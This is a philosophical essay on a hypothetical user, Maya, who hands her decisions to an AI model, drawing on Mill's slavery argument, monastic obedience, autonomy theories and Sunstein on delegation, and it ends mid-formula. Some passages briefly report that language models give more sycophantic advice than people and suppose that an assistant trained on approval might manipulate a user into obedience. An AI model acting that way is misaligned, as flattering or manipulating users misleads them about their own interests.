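Whether Maya is harmed by following the assistant's advice depends heavily on what it tells her to do. In the UK trial, a second model screened every message for harmful advice and had the chatbot rewrite any that it flagged. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages, and those they judged potentially harmful made up 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. The screening model was trained on ratings by clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors, who often disagreed about what counted as harmful. Dangerous advice on everyday problems seems rare on this evidence, but harmless advice can still be wrong for the person who gets it.

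Users' ratings are not much help in judging the quality of a chatbot's advice. Luettgau and colleagues mention an earlier study in which users rated an AI's personal advice above that of human non-experts. Akbulut and colleagues cite another in which language models were more sycophantic than people giving advice on the same questions. That sycophancy may partly explain the higher ratings.

Advice that is correct in general can also be bad for a particular person. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* summarises two expert evaluations of AI answers, one covering 900 questions about computer security and the other covering abuse carried out through technology. Telling someone to change her passwords is usually good advice, but if an abusive partner controls her phone, the change may alert him. The researchers propose judging an answer by what happens if the user follows it. By that test, an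 assistant could be right about Maya's salary and rent and still recommend the wrong city, because she never mentioned that Owen's father is ill and lives nearby.

None of this work compares people who let an AI plan their lives with similar people who planned for themselves. A proper test would have to randomly assign some people to take a job or leave a partner because a chatbot told them to. Luettgau and colleagues thought that even manipulating how serious their participants' problems were would be ethically very difficult.

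## Mill's case against selling oneself into slavery

Even if obeying the assistant made Maya better off, someone could object that nobody should be free to give up her own freedom. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the British philosopher John Stuart Mill, in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). The book defends letting adults do as they like when only they bear the consequences, so it is surprising that Mill refuses to uphold a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery.

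### The argument step by step

Mill starts from the rule that people should generally keep their agreements, but notes that the law sometimes releases a person from an agreement because it injures him. His extreme example is a contract to sell oneself into slavery. In Britain and most other "civilised countries", he writes, it would be "null and void; neither enforced by law nor by opinion".

To justify this, Mill explains that others should normally leave a person's voluntary choices alone out of concern for that person's liberty. A voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds the thing chosen desirable or at least endurable, and people usually do best when they pursue their own good by their own means.

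Mill argues that a man who sells himself into slavery uses his liberty once and gives up every later use of it. His choice is evidence that he wants to be a slave when he signs, but his still being there ten years later is not, because he would be there whether he wanted to be or not. He also can no longer pursue his own good by his own means. Mill concludes that the sale defeats the purpose for which others respected his choices, and that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

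Mill adds that these reasons apply well beyond slavery, but that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limit on their freedom, so he can't mean that giving up freedom is always wrong. In *Paternalism*, C. L. Ten (1980) points out that Mill thought Mormon polygamy violated the principle of liberty but opposed intervening against it because the women had married voluntarily. Ten thinks the slave's case is different because he gives up his freedom completely and permanently.

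### Void, but not forbidden

Mill's conclusion concerns what courts and neighbours should do when the slave wants to leave. He does not say the law should stop a man from moving into someone's house and obeying that person for life. Pérez Salazar (2021), in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, compares the slavery contract to gambling debts, which may be unenforceable even where gambling is legal.

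Ten imagines a man who sells himself into slavery, comes to detest his condition, loses his health and refuses to go on. His master takes him to court. If the court sends him back, the law is helping one person to harm another who now objects. If it refuses, it is arguably protecting him from his master rather than overruling him for his own good. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, thinks Mill should have relied on consent throughout, allowing intervention only against harm to which the victim does not consent. The slave is still an awkward case for either view because he did once consent, and a defender of either must explain why his present refusal outweighs that consent.

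One explanation treats the later slave as a different person from the man who signed. D. H. Regan argued similarly that a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may harm another person, the changed man he becomes after an accident. Ten rejects this. The two "persons" share a body and a bank account, so nobody can fine the reckless one without fining the other. The theory would also allow the state to prevent an accident that breaks the rider's leg but not one that kills him outright, since instant death leaves no later self to harm. It would be just as odd to treat the Maya who gets up at six in three months' time as a stranger whom the tired Maya has wronged.

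Ten would let courts enforce a "slavery" contract that came up for frequent renewal and limited what the master could demand. Mill might not have agreed. In a letter to the American writer Henry George, which Pérez Salazar quotes, he discussed Chinese labourers whose contracts bound them to particular employers, usually for a fixed term. Mill called this slavery too. He wanted such contracts to be a crime to enter, not just void, because he knew that people made them even when they were void. Permanence therefore can't have been his only objection. Pérez Salazar suspects that he also worried about how servile labour affected everyone else.

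### Competing readings

If people should have as much freedom as possible over a lifetime, the trouble with a slavery contract is that it reduces their total freedom. Gerald Dworkin, whom Sneddon (2001) quotes in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, held that the main reason for not allowing such contracts is to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices. He inferred that interfering with people for their own good is justified only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for them, and he thought that seat belt and motorcycle helmet laws pass this test.

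This reading could justify stopping Maya even though she has signed nothing, because people can lose future choices without a court enforcing a contract. But it could also favour her arrangement, because if the assistant clears her overdraft and gets her sleeping properly, she may have more choices in two years than if she had carried on alone. The reading also fits poorly with Mill's other views. As Ten notes, Mill lets people trade freedom for income or comfort, even at a net loss. Mill would also only warn an adult about a dangerous bridge and then let him cross, although a fall would end all his future choices.

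Sneddon objects that freedom matters mainly as a means to autonomy. He separates "shallow" autonomy, which is making a choice based on desires one wants to have, from "deep" autonomy, which is being a person who rules herself. Where they conflict, he thinks others may limit the shallow kind to protect the deep kind. Maya's message may present such a conflict, since she is deliberately choosing to stop making choices. Sneddon's view therefore counts against her arrangement more than Mill's does, but only if she no longer rules herself when she obeys orders that she asked for and can ignore.

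Mill's remark about being "free not to be free", which gave Archard's article on the slavery contract, *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990), its title, suggests a more logical objection. On this reading the sale is self-defeating, because others respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty and so have no such reason to respect a choice that destroys it. This is a weak argument for forbidding the sale, since using a power for the last time is still using it, as when someone gives away the last of her savings. The argument also extends beyond slavery. Sneddon reports that Richard Doerflinger uses it against assisted suicide, on the ground that death ends freedom altogether. It is a much better argument against enforcing the sale, because Mill then needs to claim only that respect for liberty doesn't oblige a court to return a runaway. The objection doesn't apply to Maya's resolution, which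 leaves her liberty intact.

Others doubt that anyone would sell himself fully voluntarily. According to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Pérez Salazar cites, a fully voluntary choice requires that the person be competent, free of duress and subtle manipulation, neither ignorant nor mistaken about the consequences, and not in circumstances that temporarily distort his judgement. Few people selling themselves for life would meet all of these conditions. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill himself wanted the law not to uphold permanent commitments whose obligations the person cannot competently judge. In the slavery passage, though, he describes the seller's act as voluntary and still objects to it.

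Doubts about whether Maya chose voluntarily are a bigger problem for her than the charge of self-defeat. She wrote her message at the end of a day, overdrawn and short of sleep, and such circumstances can distort judgement. She can fix that by rereading the message after a good week, but her ignorance of the consequences is harder to fix because she has agreed to orders that the assistant has not yet given.

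Robert Nozick, the American libertarian, held, against Mill, that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery (*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, 1974). According to *Voluntary Slavery* (Frederick, 2014), he gave no argument for this. The natural defence is that a person owns himself and may dispose of what he owns, so a state that refuses to recognise the sale removes one of his options. If that is right, Maya may certainly obey an assistant, and she could also have bound herself to do so.

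Ellerman (2024) replies that consent cannot legitimise any institution that in effect treats a person as a non-person, such as coverture, the old marriage law under which a wife's legal identity disappeared into her husband's. Frederick thinks such arguments confuse being like a thing with being a thing, since slaves remained persons whom courts punished for their crimes. Whoever is right about slavery, Maya keeps her whole legal identity and is still responsible for every prescription she dispenses.

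Frederick's own defence of voluntary slavery comes closest to Maya's situation. He argues that people can find out what kind of life fulfils them only by trying it, and that some might be fulfilled by living under orders. He imagines an "anxious slave" who may be capable of choosing well but finds it so painful that he would rather someone else chose for him, even if they chose much worse. But Frederick rejects contracts for life, because people make mistakes and change. He would have courts enforce contracts for a fixed term of up to about five years, which the slave could then renew.

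He insists on enforcement because he thinks servitude that a person can leave whenever she likes is only "play-acting". The anxious slave in particular would go on agonising over whether to leave. Maya's plan has this weakness too, because however much she has handed over, she still has to decide every morning whether to go on obeying. Mill would find the arrangement acceptable because she keeps that decision.

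### Engagements for life

Mill extends his case beyond slavery, doubting that any contract except one about money should leave a person with no liberty at all to withdraw. He cites the Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt, who believed that contracts involving personal relations or services should be legally binding only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by declaring the wish to.

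Mill thought this too simple, because someone who has encouraged another person to build plans around his conduct owes that person something, and a marriage may have produced children with claims of their own. He argued that these obligations should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave, but a great difference to the moral freedom. In the *Principles* he was more cautious about the legal freedom too. Where the law upheld an engagement for life, he wanted it to release people who could make a sufficient case to an impartial authority, and his main example was marriage.

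Maya owes the assistant nothing of this kind, but Owen has built many plans around her in their five years together. Mill says that a person must consider such interests before taking such a step, and is morally responsible for failing to give them proper weight. Maya would find it hard to do that if the assistant ordered her to leave Owen and she obeyed without considering the order. Mill's aside about marriage may therefore be the part of his discussion most relevant to her.

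### Revocable in law, irrevocable in practice

Mill's slavery argument, taken strictly, doesn't apply to Maya's arrangement with the assistant, because no court would enforce it and she can stop at any time. His reasoning even counts in her favour. He allows a presumption in favour of a condition that a person stays in voluntarily, so each day she carries on is some evidence that the arrangement suits her.

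That presumption depends on her being able to leave, which circumstances such as poverty can prevent even when the law allows it. As Pérez Salazar recounts, Mill observed in *The Subjection of Women* that legal separation was not a practical option for wives outside a well-off minority, and that poor education and few jobs had pushed many of them into marriage.

Suppose that after two years of obeying the assistant, Maya can no longer draw up a budget and distrusts her own judgement, whether or not it has got worse. The assistant's memory holds her reasons for taking the job and what she and Owen agreed about money, in a form she can only partly read. When she wonders whether to stop, she asks the assistant out of habit. If she then carries on, that is weak evidence that she wants to. She would be in something like the slave's position in Mill's argument, although nobody has forced her to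 do anything.

This is the best case for extending Mill's argument to Maya, but it has two difficulties. First, almost any arrangement becomes harder to leave with time. A man whose wife has handled the money for thirty years may be helpless without her, and Mill would not have called that slavery, so practical irrevocability has to mean more than that stopping would be slow and unpleasant. Second, Mill's remedy is useless here, because a court cannot refuse to enforce an order that nobody has asked it to enforce. An arrangement that lapsed unless Maya renewed it, like the contracts Ten would allow, might do more, provided she could still make up her mind when the date came.

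To support the claim, researchers would have to follow people who hand over several areas of their lives for a year or more, alongside similar people who do not, and test both groups before they start. They would need to ask users, preferably away from the assistant, whether they want to stop, and then record how many of those who want to stop manage it and how long they take. Researchers would learn little from counting the people who keep using the assistant or return to it after stopping, because contented users also keep using it, and some who return may have tried deciding for themselves and disliked it.

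Researchers would need to test lost skill, lost confidence and dependence on records separately. They could ask people to draw up a month's budget unaided soon after they stop using the assistant, and again several months later, because a skill that returns within weeks is unlikely to keep anyone from leaving. The fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards. Confidence needs its own measure because someone may budget competently and still be afraid to. To test dependence on records, researchers could give half of those leaving a readable copy of everything the assistant had stored about them, and see whether that half found it easier to stop. If most people who wanted to stop managed it within a few months, with ordinary help from friends, Maya's position would be much more like that of someone leaving a long-held job than that of Mill's slave.

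## The obedient monk and the willing servant as tests of autonomy

Philosophers test theories of personal autonomy on people who freely choose to live under another's command, because these cases divide theories that agree about most other lives. A Benedictine monk, for example, promises to obey an abbot for life, after a long trial period and for reasons he can usually explain. Mill distrusted lifelong engagements, but few people think of the monk as a slave.

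### What a monk promises

Monasteries across western Europe came to follow the Rule of Benedict, which Medieval Sourcebook's *The Rule of St. Benedict* dates to about 530. Benedict addresses his prologue to a reader who is "giving up thine own will" in order to obey (*The Holy Rule of St. Benedict*, English translation, 1949).

Joining the monastery takes about a year. In PALNI's *The Instruction for Receiving Brothers*, a translation of the chapter on admission, a man who keeps asking to join stays in the guest quarters for a few days and then moves to the novitiate, where beginners study, eat and sleep. A senior monk watches whether he takes prayer, obedience and criticism seriously, and the monks tell him everything hard about the life. After two months they read him the entire Rule and tell him that he may enter if he can keep it and is free to leave if he cannot. They read it to him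 twice more before the year ends.

He then promises stability (staying in that community), fidelity to monastic life, and obedience, according to Erie Benedictines' *The Procedure for Receiving Members* (2026). He writes out the promise himself and lays it on the altar in front of everyone, believing that God will condemn him if he breaks it. After that, the Rule gives him no right to leave. Benedict evidently expected some monks to leave anyway, since he allowed a monk who had left to return up to three times.

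Under the fifth chapter, which Bible Hub quotes in a note, monks are to carry out orders "as promptly as if God Himself had given them the command". CCEL's *If a Brother Is Commanded to Do Impossible Things* gives the full procedure for orders that seem impossible. The monk first accepts the order meekly. If the task is completely beyond his strength, he may explain why at a suitable moment, without pride or protest. If the superior still insists, he must believe that the order is good for him and obey out of love.

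*Assignment of Impossible Tasks* (Erie Benedictines, 2026) defends this rule by arguing that people often misjudge their own limits, and would never have gone to college or begun the project that changed their lives if a parent, teacher or prioress had not insisted. The argument works best when the person insisting knows the other well, as a prioress might after years in the same house.

The abbot also has duties. On important matters, the third chapter of Benedict's Rule requires him to call the whole community together, explain the question and listen to everyone, including the youngest, because God often shows them the better course. On lesser matters he consults only the senior monks. He then decides as he thinks best. Monastery of the Holy Cross, a Benedictine house, says on its website that the abbot has full authority but must adapt himself to each monk's character. A commentary published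 on Vultus Christi quotes Benedict's warning that an abbot who scrapes too eagerly at the rust may break the vessel, and concludes that no God-fearing abbot would give a monk an impossible order. A monk can therefore object to an order and expect a hearing, but he cannot veto it.

Maya had one evening to decide instead of a year. Nobody warned her about the hardships of obeying an assistant, and the assistant has no rule about when to consult anyone else. But she can stop whenever she likes without breaking a promise to God or anyone else.

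### The willing servant and the deferential wife

The willing servant is an invented figure with no fixed biography. Suppose his father served the same family, and he grew up expecting to do so too. He has thought about other work and does not want it. He lives in his employer's house, has no savings, and does whatever his employer wants. If a visitor asks why he dismissed the gardener, he says that his employer wanted it and that it isn't his place to have an opinion.

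The best-known case in this literature comes from the American philosopher Thomas Hill, who described a "deferential wife" in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and willingly moves to a new city for his job. She doesn't do this in return for his deference in other matters. She tends not to form her own interests and values, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

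Many real wives defer to their husbands because they fear violence or because a divorce would ruin them. Garnett sets these cases aside in *Ghost-Written Lives* because it is easy to explain why someone under threat is not governing herself, though he admits that doing so is unrealistic. The puzzle is whether a wife's autonomy is lacking in any way when nobody has forced her to defer. The monk and the servant are also assumed to obey without being forced.

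### Theories about how the choice was formed

On a procedural account, autonomy depends on how a person came to a choice or how she regards it, not on what she chooses. Harry Frankfurt's version concerns desires about desires. A monk who wakes before dawn for prayers may want to go back to sleep and also want to obey. According to Frankfurt, he acts autonomously if he identifies wholeheartedly with the desire that moves him, which means that he wants that desire to win, without ambivalence. A committed monk and the willing servant both meet this condition. As Stoljar reports, Andrea Westlund thinks the deferential wife would meet it too, because she seems so unambivalent about her role.

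Maya meets Frankfurt's condition on the evening she writes her message if she really wants to be someone who obeys. Three months later, when the assistant tells her to get up at six, whether she still meets it depends on her state of mind that morning. If she half resents the order and half welcomes it, she isn't wholehearted, and Frankfurt would not count her as autonomous in getting up.

Frankfurt looks only at the person's present state of mind, so critics ask what he would say about a hypnotist who implanted both the desire to obey and the approval of it. Gerald Dworkin can answer them because he requires that a person be able to reflect on her desires and revise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) summarizes him as also requiring that her deliberation be independent of manipulation by others. The monk passes, since he had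 a year to change his mind and heard about the hardships first. The threat of damnation complicates this a little, but it is hard to call a warning manipulation when the monks sincerely believe it. The servant passes unless his employer has manipulated him. Maya passes only if the assistant did not cause her wish to obey, and there is some reason to check this if the assistant was trained on users' approval.

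On John Christman's later view, a desire is authentically a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after critically reflecting on how she came to have it. Feeling alienated means judging the desire negatively or having negative feelings about it. She must also be competent to reflect. A man who joined a monastery at thirty would probably pass. The Rule also lets parents offer a young son to the monastery, and Christman would count a monk with that history as autonomous only if he looked back on it with gratitude rather than anger.

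The servant is proud of having followed his father, so he passes as well. But Paul Benson objects to this kind of test with the example of a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look". Her society's ideas about beauty are so ingrained in her that she would not have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquire them. The same could be true of a boy brought up to serve, in which case his contentment may show only how thorough his upbringing was.

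Christman's test is harder for Maya to pass because her wish has a short history and is easy to regret. If, once she is rested, she looks back on that evening and feels embarrassed, the wish to obey was not authentically hers. Some Claude users similarly later disowned messages they had let it write.

Marilyn Friedman holds that, to be autonomous, a person must act on wants that she has reflectively endorsed and that express what she really cares about. The reflection need not be conscious or lengthy, and it can involve feelings. Her account is content-neutral, meaning that what a person chooses never by itself makes the choice non-autonomous. Friedman allows that a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage may be autonomous. The woman may know that staying will compromise her future autonomy and rank other values above it. Friedman does think,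 however, that choices made under coercion are less likely to show what a person really cares about.

The monk makes this kind of ranking, and on Friedman's view he is autonomous. But she treats autonomy as a matter of degree. People who embrace what she calls "autonomy-devaluing norms" can still be autonomous, though less so than people who reject those norms. The monk and the servant would both be autonomous to this lesser degree. Maya would be too, if obeying serves something she cares about deeply, such as a calmer life, and isn't just what she wanted after a bad night.

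Buss's account of autonomy is even less demanding. In Stoljar's summary, she counts people as self-governing unless an affliction such as fatigue, anxiety or depression seriously distorts their reasoning. Of the three, only Maya has an obvious problem on this account, because she is tired.

### Theories about self-worth and answering for oneself

Weak substantive accounts of autonomy also require a certain attitude to oneself, although they don't rule out any choice because of its content. Benson came to think that a sense of worthiness to act was missing in cases like the student's. He defined this as regarding oneself as competent to answer for one's conduct, given the demands one thinks others might appropriately make.

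The humility at the centre of the Rule is compatible with Benson's condition. One step on Benedict's "ladder" of humility is to believe sincerely that one is the lowest of all, but thinking oneself lowly before God is different from thinking oneself unfit to answer for anything. The procedure for impossible orders assumes that a monk can judge his own strength and give reasons worth hearing, and an abbot who consults the youngest members assumes something similar about them. A monk who uses these rights without embarrassment meets the condition.

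The servant could probably explain why he serves, but he thinks it is not his place to answer for what he does in service. Maya answers for prescriptions every working day, and she can think she is bad at budgets without thinking she is unfit to account for her life. Benson would probably count her as autonomous.

Westlund's condition requires people to be disposed to hold themselves answerable to outside criticism for the commitments that guide their actions. Her dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), argues that extreme self-abnegating deference undermines this kind of responsibility. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, she adds that she was never strongly tempted to base self-governance on a "true" self. She therefore does not need to decide whether deference belongs to a person's real character.

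Westlund illustrates the condition with two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to respond to other people's criticisms, even if they never convince her, and the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. She calls her account formal because it doesn't require anyone to accept particular values. Benson doubts that it can stay neutral, since people who hold themselves answerable must already apply some expectation to themselves.

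Whether the monk meets the condition depends on whether he must defend each order or only his commitment to obedience. He will often be unable to defend an order, because he may not know why the abbot sent him to the kitchen. He can defend the commitment well, and may have done so to his parents for years. Westlund writes of answering for "action-guiding commitments", which suggests that defending the commitment is enough. The servant fails because he can only repeat what his employer wants.

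Maya obeys the assistant because she was losing money and sleep over her own poor decisions and wanted to see whether someone else's plan would do better. Westlund would count her as autonomous if she is willing to discuss those reasons with someone who thinks them bad. Owen, however, would be entitled to ask about her particular decisions as well as her general policy of obeying. If she leaves him and can say only that the assistant told her to, she has hardly answered for leaving him, even if she has answered for obeying the assistant.

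### Theories about the choice itself and the conditions of life

On a strong substantive account, some choices or conditions of life are incompatible with autonomy however they came about. Thomas Hill thinks the deferential wife fails to respect herself as a moral equal. According to Stoljar, Sonya Charles holds that nobody can autonomously prefer to be enslaved or subservient. Applied strictly, this account would rule out all three, though a defender could argue that the monk subjects himself to God and the Rule rather than to another man.

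Marina Oshana judges autonomy by a person's circumstances. She holds that an autonomous person has "de facto power and authority" over the choices and actions that matter to the direction of her life. A medieval serf lacked this, even if he approved of the arrangement, because his lord controlled the general and routine aspects of his life. Oshana says the deferential wife also lacks autonomy because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be. Stoljar distinguishes this account from views that exclude certain preferences, since it doesn't depend on what a person wants. A newly freed prisoner who would rather be back in prison is autonomous on Oshana's account, provided that he can reason competently.

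The monk fails Oshana's test because someone else decides his work, travel and daily schedule. Modern law may allow him to leave, but he has no property and has built his whole life inside the monastery. The servant fails for similar reasons.

Maya seems surprisingly autonomous. She still has her own salary, her own home and every legal power she had before. Her case resembles the "Would-be Surrendered Woman", an example Garnett reports from Oshana's book. That woman has real control over her life but does not want it, and Oshana counts her as autonomous. But a power Maya never uses may be worth little to her, and after a year of perfect obedience an observer might see no difference between her days and the monk's.

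| Theorist and condition | Monk | Willing servant | Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: wholehearted identification with the desire one acts on | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, except when she is in two minds |
| Dworkin: ability to reflect and revise, free of manipulation | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless the assistant produced the wish to obey |
| Christman: no alienation after reflecting on the desire's history | Autonomous if he joined as an adult and does not regret how he came to it | Autonomous, though his upbringing makes this doubtful | Uncertain, because she may come to regret how the wish arose |
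| Friedman: reflective endorsement of what one really cares about | Autonomous to a lesser degree | Autonomous to a lesser degree | The same, if obeying serves a deep concern |
| Benson: regarding oneself as competent to answer for one's conduct | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Probably autonomous |
| Westlund: readiness to answer criticism of one's commitments | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous, if she will defend her reasons |
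| Charles: no preference for subservience | Probably not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, if wanting orders is wanting to be subservient |
| Oshana: practical control over one's life | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous for now |

These verdicts apply each theorist's condition to the cases as described here, and small changes in the description would alter several of them.

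### Objections and replies

Procedural theorists seem to allow that a person can be fully autonomous for forty years without making another important decision. The servant chose once to serve and still approves of the arrangement, so for Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman, his employer's later orders need not make him less autonomous. That is hard to accept if self-government means running one's own life.

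Proceduralists can reply that an autonomous life may be bad in other ways. The servant may be unfree, since freedom concerns what a person can do, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind their actions are their own. He may also be a victim of injustice. Garnett, who is not a proceduralist about deference, makes a similar point about a "doting wife" who serves her husband's interests even when that means defying his wishes. He thinks that her autonomy is intact, but that her husband is exploiting her if he does nothing for her in return.

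A procedural theorist might also deny that the servant has stopped deciding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, anyone who forms an intention must treat her own judgement as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should follow someone else's command. But this is true of everyone who acts, including a woman who hands her purse to a mugger, so it cannot show that the servant governs his life in any sense worth having.

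A different objection to theorists who exclude choices by their content is that they treat a considered religious commitment as if it were a symptom. The monk heard about the hardships for a year before making his promise, yet on these theories the choice wasn't really his because of what he chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral and political autonomy warns that, if nobody can autonomously enter a life under authority, "autonomous" will apply only to ways of living that the theorist already finds acceptable. Garnett adds that mistaken values do not show a failure of self-government, just as a country can govern itself badly without being ruled by foreigners.

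One reply comes from *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, which argues that autonomy depends on being responsive to reasons and that this requirement does not take the self out of self-government. On that view, someone whom no reason could persuade to stop obeying lacks part of what it takes to run a life. The reply may work against a servant who never considers reasons to stop, but it is weaker against a monk who has considered them and stayed.

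Others argue that calling someone non-autonomous is not in itself disrespectful, and that autonomy is one good among several. The monk could even agree with Oshana, since he set out to give up his own will and her verdict implies that he succeeded. He would be insulted by the claim that his vow was not his own act, but Oshana's account doesn't depend on that claim.

Intuitions about cases are unlikely to settle the dispute. Khader (2020) observes that some theorists conclude from the case of a woman who reflectively endorses submitting to her husband that traditional lives can be autonomous, while others think any theory that implies this must be wrong.

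### Making the vow and living under it

Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask separately whether the monk was autonomous when he made the vow and whether he is autonomous while living under it. Garnett gives the example of a woman who has always dreamt of serving in the army. She enlists freely in wartime and is sent to a combat zone, where the army shoots deserters. She has lost much of her control over her life, but it is the life she chose. Garnett, borrowing terms from Clare Chambers, says that she has second-order autonomy but lacks first-order autonomy. In the terms used here, her second-order choice was autonomous, though her later obedience is not.

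The firing squad makes this verdict easy to accept for the soldier. To explain what is missing when nobody is threatened, Garnett defines "practical deference". A person defers in this sense if she treats the fact that someone else wants something as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. A robber's threat gives his victim the same kind of reason. She would have just as much reason to give him her ring instead of her purse, or to stand on one leg, if he wanted that. The deferential wife treats her husband's wishes this way without any threat. Garnett concludes that she is under another's rule even though she freely accepts it.

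On this analysis, the monk made his vow autonomously but has less autonomy in carrying it out. Under the Rule, he is to believe that a difficult order is good for him, which sounds like trust in the abbot's judgement, but he must obey even if his own explanation was better. The servant is a clearer case of reduced autonomy because he considers only his employer's wishes.

Maya may not fit the definition, because Garnett distinguishes deferring to someone's will from deferring to an expert. To tell them apart, he imagines discovering that his doctor, who has a grudge against him, wants him to take one medicine but privately judges another to be better for him. If he is deferring to her expertise, he will take the second. Suppose Maya learned that the company behind her assistant wanted users to move to expensive cities, but the assistant's analysis favoured staying. If she would follow the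 analysis, she is treating the assistant as an expert on her interests and has not put herself under the company's rule.

This defence has two limits. Garnett allows that relying on another's judgement can also undermine autonomy, but leaves it to others to say when. Expertise is also easier to recognise in medicine than in judging how much five years with Owen matter. An assistant can know what flats cost in the other city, but it is less clear what expertise it could have when it tells her to leave him.

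*The Abnegated Self* discusses people who seem to transfer their agency to something outside themselves, which it treats as going further than ordinary deference or giving up agency within an institution's limits. The Rule, the abbot's duty to consult and the company of other monks all limit the monk's obedience. Maya's message sets no limits, so she could give away more than he does, though she can take it back more easily.

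Catriona Mackenzie, in Stoljar's account, divides autonomy further, into three dimensions: the opportunities to direct one's life, the skills to do so, and a sense of being entitled to. A monk may have the skills and the sense of entitlement but few of the opportunities. This describes him well, but Stoljar asks whether someone who has only some of the dimensions can be fully autonomous, which reopens the original disagreement.

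### What would change the verdict on Maya

Suppose that Maya obeys because she despises herself. She thinks that all her decisions have been disasters and that what she wants hardly matters. Benson would no longer count her as autonomous. He describes a woman whose husband, a doctor she trusts, treats her excitable temperament as an illness until she loses confidence in her own mind. The woman can still reason well, but she no longer thinks herself fit to act on her reasoning. Frankfurt's verdict on Maya could stay the same, since she could be wholehearted about giving up.

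But some self-distrust is reasonable. Carolyn McLeod, who also makes self-trust a condition of autonomy, holds that it has to be justified and that people can trust themselves too little as well as too much. Maya ends most months overdrawn, so she has reason to doubt her budgeting. She has no similar record of failure with partners, so if her doubts about money have led her to doubt her judgment about Owen, the evidence doesn't support that further doubt.

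Suppose instead that Maya thinks well enough of herself but cannot say why she obeys. This changes Westlund's verdict. Her inability may be hard to notice, because an assistant supplies reasons with its orders. Garnett calls a related problem "hidden deference", in which people can list convincing reasons for an action, sometimes ones the other party gave them, but act only because the other party wants it. A friend could test Maya by arguing with her. She is answering for herself if she thinks about the objection and replies to it, even badly, but probably not if she types it into the assistant and reads out the response. Friedman might still count Maya as autonomous, since on Friedman's account people can endorse their wants without putting the endorsement into words.

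Finally, suppose that Maya can no longer leave the arrangement. She has moved to the other city, Owen has gone, she has lost touch with her friends, and the assistant pays her bills from accounts she no longer knows how to manage. Oshana, who was lenient with her at the start, would now say that she lacks practical control. On Frankfurt's and Christman's procedural theories, she would still be autonomous while she remained content, which is what critics of those theories find hardest to accept. If she wanted to leave and could not, she would be acting on a desire she no longer endorsed, and Frankfurt and Christman would agree with Oshana that she was not autonomous.

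## Choosing not to choose

Under most theories of autonomy, Maya's decision to hand over her choices can count as her own, whether or not the months of obedience that follow do. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends delegation by appealing to such decisions. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), he argues that people have limited attention and often know that they lack information or are prone to bias, so they sometimes want someone else to choose for them. Many would rather let an institution they trust choose their retirement plan, and may be willing to pay for the service.

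On this view, declining to choose is a way of running your own affairs. An employer who makes every worker pick a pension fund, for the workers' own good, overrides those who had decided to leave the choice to someone else. Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism". In *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, he finds it more appealing for the employer to ask workers to pick but provide a default for anyone who would rather not.

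Sunstein gives a more everyday example in *Second-Order Decisions* (2023). For years he politely asked a friend where he wanted to have lunch, until the friend said he hated deciding and told Sunstein to do it. *Second-Order Agency* (2024) distinguishes first-order agency, which is making one's own choices, from second-order agency, which is deciding whether and when to make them. It extends the argument to software by including an algorithm among the possible delegates.

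Making people choose is therefore not neutral. If an assistant answered Maya with a list of questions because thinking would be good for her, it would be overriding a preference she had stated plainly. A company could also have its assistant refuse for reasons that aren't paternalistic, such as doubts about the program's competence or concern for Owen. Sunstein thinks the wisdom of handing over a decision depends largely on how burdensome it is to make and how much harm errors would do, and he doesn't claim that handing over is usually wise.

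### Costs before and at the moment of choice

Sunstein worked out the underlying theory with the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999) describe second-order decisions, or second-order choices, by which people settle in advance how they will handle later ones. Someone who resolves never to drink before dinner has made one, and so has someone who leaves the investments to her husband. The strategies differ in how much thought they take beforehand and how much they take when the moment comes:

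| | Little thought at the moment of choice | Much thought at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Little thought beforehand** | Low-Low: flipping a coin, taking small steps | Low-High: delegation |
| **Much thought beforehand** | High-Low: rules, routines | High-High: deliberating at both stages |

Delegation is Low-High because the delegate still has to think hard when the time comes. If the delegate finds the decision easy, Sunstein says, the case is closer to Low-Low. An assistant that answers in seconds seems to fit that description, so few methods besides flipping a coin take as little effort.

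Deciding whether to delegate, and to whom, can also take a lot of thought. The Benedictine novice spent a year on this decision, while Maya spent an evening.

Sunstein generally regards High-High as a bad idea, but allows exceptions for very important decisions where nothing else will ensure accuracy. His examples include taking a job and leaving a marriage, which are close to the two largest questions in Maya's message. Her budget and bedtime, by contrast, recur in much the same form, and he favours rules for such decisions. She could set a weekly spending limit once and stop thinking about it. If she kept breaking her own rules, she would have a reason to delegate, which he notes people may do when self-control is particularly difficult.

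He recommends small, reversible steps when the consequences of a choice are hard to foresee. In one of his examples, Jane lives with Robert before deciding whether to marry him. Maya could ask the company for a three-month trial in the other city to learn things about the job that neither she nor the assistant knows now.

### A simple rule, with numbers

Sunstein's general advice is to choose the strategy with the lowest sum of decision costs and error costs. For a single decision, this gives a simple rule. Maya should delegate when

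D + S < M + E

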